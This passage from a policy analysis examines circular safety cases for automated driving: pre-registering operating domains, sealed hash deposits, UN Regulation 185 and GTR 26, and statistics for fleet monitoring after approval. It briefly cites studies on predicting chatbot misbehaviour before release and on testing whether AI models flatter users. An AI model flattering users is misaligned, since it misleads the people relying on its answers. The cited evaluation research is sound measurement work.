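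People can also register a plan and then depart from it. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use a registration form while building models to predict depression in teenagers. They then asked what the students would do if a model did worse than expected on the test data. Three described going back to the test data in ways that could spoil the result unless they reported every step. One student also pointed out that a motivated researcher could depart from the plan without anyone noticing. A driving registry would therefore need someone to compare each submission with its entry.

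### Vehicle tests and machine learning

No one appears to have published a proposal to register the boundary of an operating domain before testing it. In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) make fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of automated and human-driven vehicles after deployment. They ask researchers to document their decisions and justify any outcomes they leave out, but not to register a plan first.

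Consumer safety ratings come closer to registering the boundary in advance. ANCAP, which rates new cars in Australia and New Zealand, requires the manufacturer to submit the expected protection at every point on a test grid before anyone prepares the tests. ANCAP then tests a random selection of points and corrects the manufacturer's overall prediction to match the results. For automatic braking and lane support, the manufacturer must also submit the expected performance in every test scenario.

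Euro NCAP has similar steps. The contents of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) list performance predictions followed by verification tests. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets conditions for laboratories that check a manufacturer's claims, including tests with glare and obstructed views.

A regulator could adapt this to an operating domain, although none of these documents suggests it. The developer would predict a failure rate for every cell, and independent testers would check cells chosen at random. If the predictions implied 4 failures in those cells and the testers found 12, the regulator could provisionally triple the predicted rates in all the other cells. This would penalize a developer who included cells because the system had passed there by luck.

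Machine learning researchers have made only limited use of registration. NeurIPS held workshops in 2020 and 2021 that accepted papers before the researchers ran the experiments, but Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Software engineers often don't even write down their hypotheses. Reyes and colleagues found a statistical hypothesis in only 29% of the 49 experiments they surveyed.

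### Software that changes every week

A developer might object that its software will have changed long before the tests end. The 11,000 motorway trips would take at least 2,750 hours of driving in daytime rain. Even with 50 cars, that could mean months of waiting for rain, while engineers release an update every week.

Some changes need only a dated amendment. If a weather station closes, for example, the developer can name a replacement before seeing any more results. Registered reports offer a model for this. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that researchers may make only minor changes to an accepted plan, and only with the editor's approval.

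Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a detailed example of an amended registration. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they predicted how often a new chatbot model would misbehave in 20 ways by having it respond to messages from earlier conversations. They registered their predictions with OSF on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, without changing the hypotheses or statistical tests. They say nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21.

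They then found two mistakes in the figures they were using for comparison. Both corrections made their own method look worse. The effect of all these changes is clearest in their test of whether the method beat predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favorable if the method were really no better:

| Version | Outcomes already seen? | p-value |
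|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | No | 0.13 |
| Amended predictions | No | 0.006 |
| After corrections | Yes | 0.047 |

The last figure is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation. Because they dated and reported each version, readers can see how much the result depends on the revisions. Readers still have to trust the team that nobody looked at the data early, since OpenAI held it. In a driving approval, the registry could withhold the results from anyone who can amend the entry.

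If the driving software changes, an amendment cannot make the test valid for the new version, because held-out results apply only to the version tested. The practical solution is to keep one release unchanged for the registered test while engineers work on the next. This is a real burden, but developers would face it even without registration.

### Learning from the tests

Engineers test vehicles largely to find faults, and they should be able to act on what they learn. Registration allows this as long as the developer separates exploratory tests, which suggest changes, from the confirming tests that support the safety case. For example, if the system fails in spray from trucks during exploratory testing, the developer can exclude heavy truck traffic and register the new boundary before the confirming tests.

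Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two stages, which would suit this division. Researchers record the question, the data and the measure of success before training a model. After development but before the final test, they record the finished model and any changes to the earlier plan. A driving developer could first register the proposed domain and the attributes it might use to restrict that domain, then register the final boundary. The regulator would see how far the boundary had moved and, as in the ten-attribute calculation, roughly how many other boundaries the developer could have drawn.

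Clear labels help with results that do not fit clearly into either group. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of software that classifies maintenance and safety reports, marks analyses as preplanned, added later but before their results were known, or prompted by results. It separately labels analyses that follow an earlier study's design but were never registered. A developer could use that label for an old company test procedure instead of claiming it was part of the registered plan.

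A registration can include a prediction about failures nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. A kind that common should appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which brought the total allowed chance of error to 5%. The calculation assumes that their search would find anything that appeared at least ten times, so a driving-system developer using this method would have to show that its own search was equally thorough.

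### Trade secrets and sealed deposits

A competitor could learn where a system is weak from the boundary, the planned tests and the expected failure rates. One student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues worried similarly that other researchers might copy ideas. OSF and AsPredicted, another registry, already let people keep a dated plan private until they choose to release it.

If the developer does not trust the registry with the text, it can make a sealed deposit instead:

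1. The developer writes the entry, adds a long random string and runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code.
2. The registry publishes the code and the date. Nobody can work out the entry from the code.
3. After the tests, the developer gives the file to the regulator, who runs it through the same function. Changing even one digit of the rain limit would produce a different code.

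A developer could seal 20 entries with different boundaries and open only the one that succeeds, which gives it 20 chances to pass by luck. The registry should therefore number every deposit and require the developer to open all of them. The regulator also needs to read the full plan before the tests so that it can object, so the developer can keep a sealed deposit secret from competitors but should show it to the regulator. Independent testers could seal their own plans to show that they did not change the definition of failure after seeing the results.

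### A registered plan can still be a bad one

Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can register a test that uses unrepresentative data or a poor measure of success. Likewise, if the developer in the night-rain example had registered its mix of tests and followed it exactly, it would still have reported less than half the true failure rate.

Gringras found a comparable mistake in a registered study. Some of the original questions, meant to test whether AI models flatter users by agreeing with them, instead tested factual recall. Gringras added suitable questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison. A driving regulator who read the entry before testing could likewise catch a missing condition, such as night rain, when adding it would mean changing a line in the plan instead of repeating thousands of trips.

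## What approval rules require, and what driving after approval adds

A regulator needs legal power to demand fresh tests, an outside search or a registered boundary. The main new source of that power is a pair of rules on automated driving that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted on June 24, 2026.

UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and other places where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has the same technical foundation but is not binding, so the US, China, Canada and others decide whether to write it into national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026, a law firm's overview).

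Regulation No. 185 has not taken effect. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, and they have six months to object. It fails only if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Guidance on interpreting both rules is still a draft that the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

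### Who draws the domain and who tests it

Under both rules, the manufacturer proposes the operating domain. Sidley says the description must include geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. The definition in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers the conditions in which a feature "is designed to operate". Like SAE's definition, this concerns intent, but a manufacturer can still see the test results before deciding what it intended. Neither law firm mentions a duty to explain how the manufacturer chose the boundary.

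The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, sees little need for more detailed rules about the domain. It points out that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define the domain precisely, because a loose definition means more validation work. But a precise definition does not prevent circularity, since narrower exclusions more easily fit noise in the test results.

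The manufacturer runs most of the tests, in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The authority checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and it may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. The rules set no general pass mark. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

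A coverage check would catch a developer who had never tested night rain, but not the shuttle developer, who tested all 40 combinations and then dropped 14. To catch the shuttle developer, the authority would have to use its power to ask for more tests, which it may or may not judge necessary.

The type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN regulation. Under the GTR, a country can designate another assessor. Manufacturers also need periodic independent audits of their safety management, both internal and external. Other countries will accept the result of the first review. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the UK's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. If one authority approved a circular safety case, vehicles could therefore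 go on the road in many countries without a second expert review.

### Whether development tests may count twice

Sidley and Inside Global Tech both describe the UN rules at some length, but neither mentions a provision on whether the tests used to define a domain may also serve as proof that the domain is safe. The omission does not show that the rules allow this.

In the carmakers' comments on the January draft of the GTR, the Alliance complained that the section on real-world testing did not clearly distinguish between development and validation testing. The Alliance was mainly worried about how the section would fit with US state permits, but the shuttle developer would benefit from the same ambiguity. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists late changes to the companion UN regulation's numbering, punctuation, fallback and data recording provisions,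 but nothing about this distinction.

The guidance cannot ban reuse, because it is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations. It could still advise authorities to ask when each test took place. A ban would have to come from the second phase of UN work, which has just begun. A European Commission paper from October lists testing and "evidence generation" for the safety case among the items that need further consideration, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

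The Alliance doubts that more outside checking would help. It argues that third-party testers may lack the technical capacity to assess a system across the full range of complex situations, and that reviews of a company's processes depend on the reviewer's judgment. This is a fair objection to asking a small national authority to repeat a carmaker's simulation program, but detecting circularity takes much less expertise. The authority needs a dated list of tests and a dated history of changes to the domain's boundary. If the developer last changed the boundary in response to tests in May, and every test in the safety case dates from May or earlier, nothing in the file independently confirms the final domain.

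### Approval in Europe and self-certification in the United States

The European Commission's existing type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles set performance requirements, specify tests, and require the manufacturer to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The specified tests help reduce circularity because the developer did not choose them, although it knows about them in advance, as carmakers did with the driver's-side crash test. The EU will probably add the UN regulation to this framework soon, according to Inside Global Tech.

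In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specific to ADS was in force in May 2026. NHTSA acts mainly after deployment, by investigating defects and enforcing its standards. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, warned the agency that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA to evaluate them itself or require independent experts to do so. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and validation. It is taking comments until July 2027.

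UL 4600 allows its independent assessor to work for the developer, so the standard alone would not provide the outside check that Consumer Reports wants. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) classifies the standard as a process measure, a way of reducing risk during design and development, rather than a measure of how well the vehicle drives.

States have more direct control over where driverless cars operate. When California barred Waymo from freeways, the regulator redrew the domain, not the developer.

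### Driving after approval as a test

Driving after approval directly samples the distribution of operating conditions. Passengers choose the trips and the weather varies naturally, so nobody has to estimate how often rain, darkness and a cyclist occur together. As long as the domain's boundary and the software stay the same, the first months of service are effectively a held-out test.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives in-service monitoring a similar role, calling for an early indication when a vehicle responds differently than expected from its pre-approval assessment. It also notes that the conditions a vehicle meets may differ slightly from its ODD, which is another reason to monitor it.

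How early the indication comes depends on the mileage. Suppose a serious event happens on average once per million miles, independently of earlier events. The chance of seeing at least one in *m* miles is

1 − e^(−*m*/1,000,000)

which reaches 95% when *m* is about 3 million. This is the rule of three in reverse. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day covers 100,000 miles a day, so it needs 30 days.

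A single event shows that the hazard exists but gives little information about how common it is. One event in 3 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one per 119 million miles to one per 540,000. But if the safety case claimed a rate of no more than one per 10 million miles, an event this early would be a strong reason to re-examine that claim, because a system that met it would have at most a 26% chance of an event within 3 million miles.

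Near misses can give an earlier warning. European Commission researchers tested possible warning signs on SHRP2, a large record of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For a crash and a stretch of normal driving picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead would indicate that the crash was riskier about 88% of the time. Time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, would do so about 83% of the time.

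If an automated fleet had near-crashes and crashes in the same proportion, the chance of at least one crash or near-crash would reach 95% in about six days instead of 30. But an automated vehicle may fail without any near-crashes first. For example, it may drive into floodwater without having followed another car too closely beforehand.

### Costs and gaps in the road record

Collecting this evidence on public roads puts other road users at risk, whereas a track test can use a dummy in place of a pedestrian. If serious events occur once per million miles on average, it takes 3 million miles of driving to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and an average of three will occur over that distance. Service data should therefore be used to check a safety case that is already strong, not to make up for missing tests.

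The record may also be incomplete. If only half of all serious events reach the regulator, the chance of hearing about none in 3 million miles rises from 5% to 22%, and the fleet must drive 6 million miles to bring it back to 5%. The UN rules require quick notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones and periodic reports on broader trends. Carmakers and consumer advocates disagree about how much to report.

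The Alliance objects that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that one based on towing could include minor bumps that only damage a sensor. Many trivial reports would make serious ones harder to notice. Consumer Reports asks for more context: whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether a remote worker was involved and how many miles the fleet drove with the system engaged. The mileage is essential because three crashes in 300,000 miles is a rate 100 times higher than three in 30 million. In the US, NHTSA has instead streamlined its crash-reporting requirements to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

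Software updates split the driving record between versions. If the 1,000-vehicle fleet receives a new release every week, each release accumulates 700,000 miles, which gives only a 50% chance of revealing a hazard that occurs once per million miles. The 3 million miles then cover more than four versions, and the good record of the earlier ones could mask a fault introduced in the last, like Waymo's school-bus error. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, suggests an international incident database where manufacturers would also document software updates and the reasons for them. With mileage for each version, a regulator could at least see how much driving the current software had done.

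A large fleet also gathers its miles quickly, but miles gathered over a short period cover a narrower range of conditions. A fleet that drives only in June encounters no snow, however many vehicles it has, and vehicles in the same city encounter the same storms and street closures. Three million miles driven in one month are therefore weaker evidence about a year-round domain than the same mileage spread over all seasons.

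Finally, the developer can reintroduce the circularity by using the fleet's results to redefine the operating domain. Suppose the fleet has one serious event in 3 million miles, in fog, and fog accounts for 2% of the driving. With the event included, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is one per 630,000 miles. If the developer excludes fog from the domain and removes the foggy miles from the record, 2.94 million miles remain with no serious events, and the bound appears to improve to one per 980,000 miles.

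Keeping the vehicles out of fog may be the right response that afternoon. But the event should stay in the old domain's record, and the new domain should start its own record at zero miles. The developer could register the new boundary before that count begins.

### Expanding in stages

A developer can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by starting with a small fleet and adding vehicles as evidence accumulates. This helps mainly because fewer vehicles are on the road while people report the first event, investigate it and decide what to do. It does not reduce the mileage needed to find the fault.

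Suppose that takes ten days. The table shows how many further events to expect in the meantime, with every vehicle driving 100 miles a day:

| Vehicles | Days to reach 3 million miles | Further events if the true rate is one per million miles | Further events if it is one per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1 | 10 |

Keeping the fleet small helps most when the safety case is badly wrong. If the developer believes the rate is one event per million miles but it is really one per 100,000, a fleet of 1,000 will have its first event after about a day and ten more before anyone stops it. A fleet of 50 will have its first event after about 20 days, and probably no more than one other before it stops.

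The developer could set a mileage for each stage in advance. Fifty vehicles would need 60 days to drive 300,000 miles, and if they had no serious events, the upper bound on the serious event rate would be one per 100,000 miles. Two hundred vehicles could then drive a million miles in 50 days, which would lower the bound to one per 330,000 miles if they also had no serious events. The fleet could then grow to 1,000. If an event interrupts a stage, the developer should not simply repeat the stage until one attempt is free of events.

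Such a schedule works only if each stage resembles the next. A clean record in quiet suburbs is weak evidence about a city center, so a developer who adds new conditions along with new vehicles needs separate evidence for those conditions. Some problems appear only in large fleets. A trial with 50 cars might never have revealed the backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut.

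How the UN rules will treat expansion into new areas is unsettled. The Alliance complains that the GTR is unclear about changes to the ODD after certification. Under a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer might not need to modify the ODD to enter a new area within the ODD's existing limits, if it has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or driving behavior in the new area differed from those the system had shown it could handle.

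"Considered" is a low standard because driving models can do noticeably worse in places missing from their training data. In the US, NHTSA (2025) proposed a program called AV STEP, whose application form includes an "operational baseline" and a "location sheet". A regulator that receives separate information about each location could also ask for local test results at that point, before the system carries passengers there.
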